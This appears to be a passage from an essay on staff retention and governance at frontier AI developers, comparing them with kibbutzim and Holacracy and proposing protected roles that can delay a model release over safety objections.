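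Researchers at frontier AI developers resemble the kibbutz's high earners, but the sums are far larger. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match such offers individually because it paid people at the same level by the same rules. He also said that many of his staff had turned Meta down. If so, they gave up a lot of money because they believed in the company's purpose or its leaders.

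But a rising share price discourages people from leaving, just as a kibbutz's common property does. Suppose a researcher could earn $3 million a year at a rival, and her current employer pays her $1 million plus shares that she receives only if she stays. If this year's shares are worth $2 million, she loses nothing by staying. If they fall to $500,000, staying costs her $1.5 million, and her choice starts to show how much she values the employer's purpose. Low turnover at a developer whose value is rising fast is therefore weak evidence of shared belief, as was the commitment that kibbutz members appeared to have before 1985.

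This is awkward for safety, because a long delay to a profitable model could lower the share price and raise the cost of staying. A developer could prepare by promising staff that some of their pay won't depend on the share price during a safety delay. Recruits could also show commitment by accepting lower pay, but this no longer shows commitment once most of them expect to become rich from their shares. Selecting people for commitment is also risky, since a group that shares one belief may be slow to notice that the belief is wrong.

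Like productive people, those who care most about an organisation's quality are likely to leave when it declines. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that they are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people to complain. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. He warned the public by leaving, but OpenAI also lost a senior critic. If an organisation made a severance offer like Zappos's after changing its purpose, it would speed up this loss by paying its strongest objectors to go.

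A developer also should not hold on to people the way a kibbutz did. Members who left a kibbutz lost their share of its property, but they could say what they liked about the kibbutz. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and dropped the terms. Employees may be the only people who know about a danger, so a developer should never make shares that reward them for staying conditional on their silence.

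Communes are also a poor guide because their members bore most of the loss when they failed, and people outside hardly noticed. AI researchers who leave, however, take their knowledge to a competitor, which may be more or less careful than the company they left. Employees who stay can also use their power badly. In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated their own board by threatening to leave, and people outside the company had no part in it.

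Holacracy's process for handling objections could still be useful with one change. Under its second test, an objection is valid only if the proposal would harm one of the objector's own roles, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous to the public might have no valid objection. A developer could create roles whose stated purpose is to protect people outside the company, and let whoever holds them delay a release until management has answered a reasoned objection or the board has voted on it. Managers should not be able to remove someone from such a role while an objection is open, as a circle lead could under the standard rules. The developer should also put these rights in its charter, because a chief executive could withdraw rights granted only by memo.
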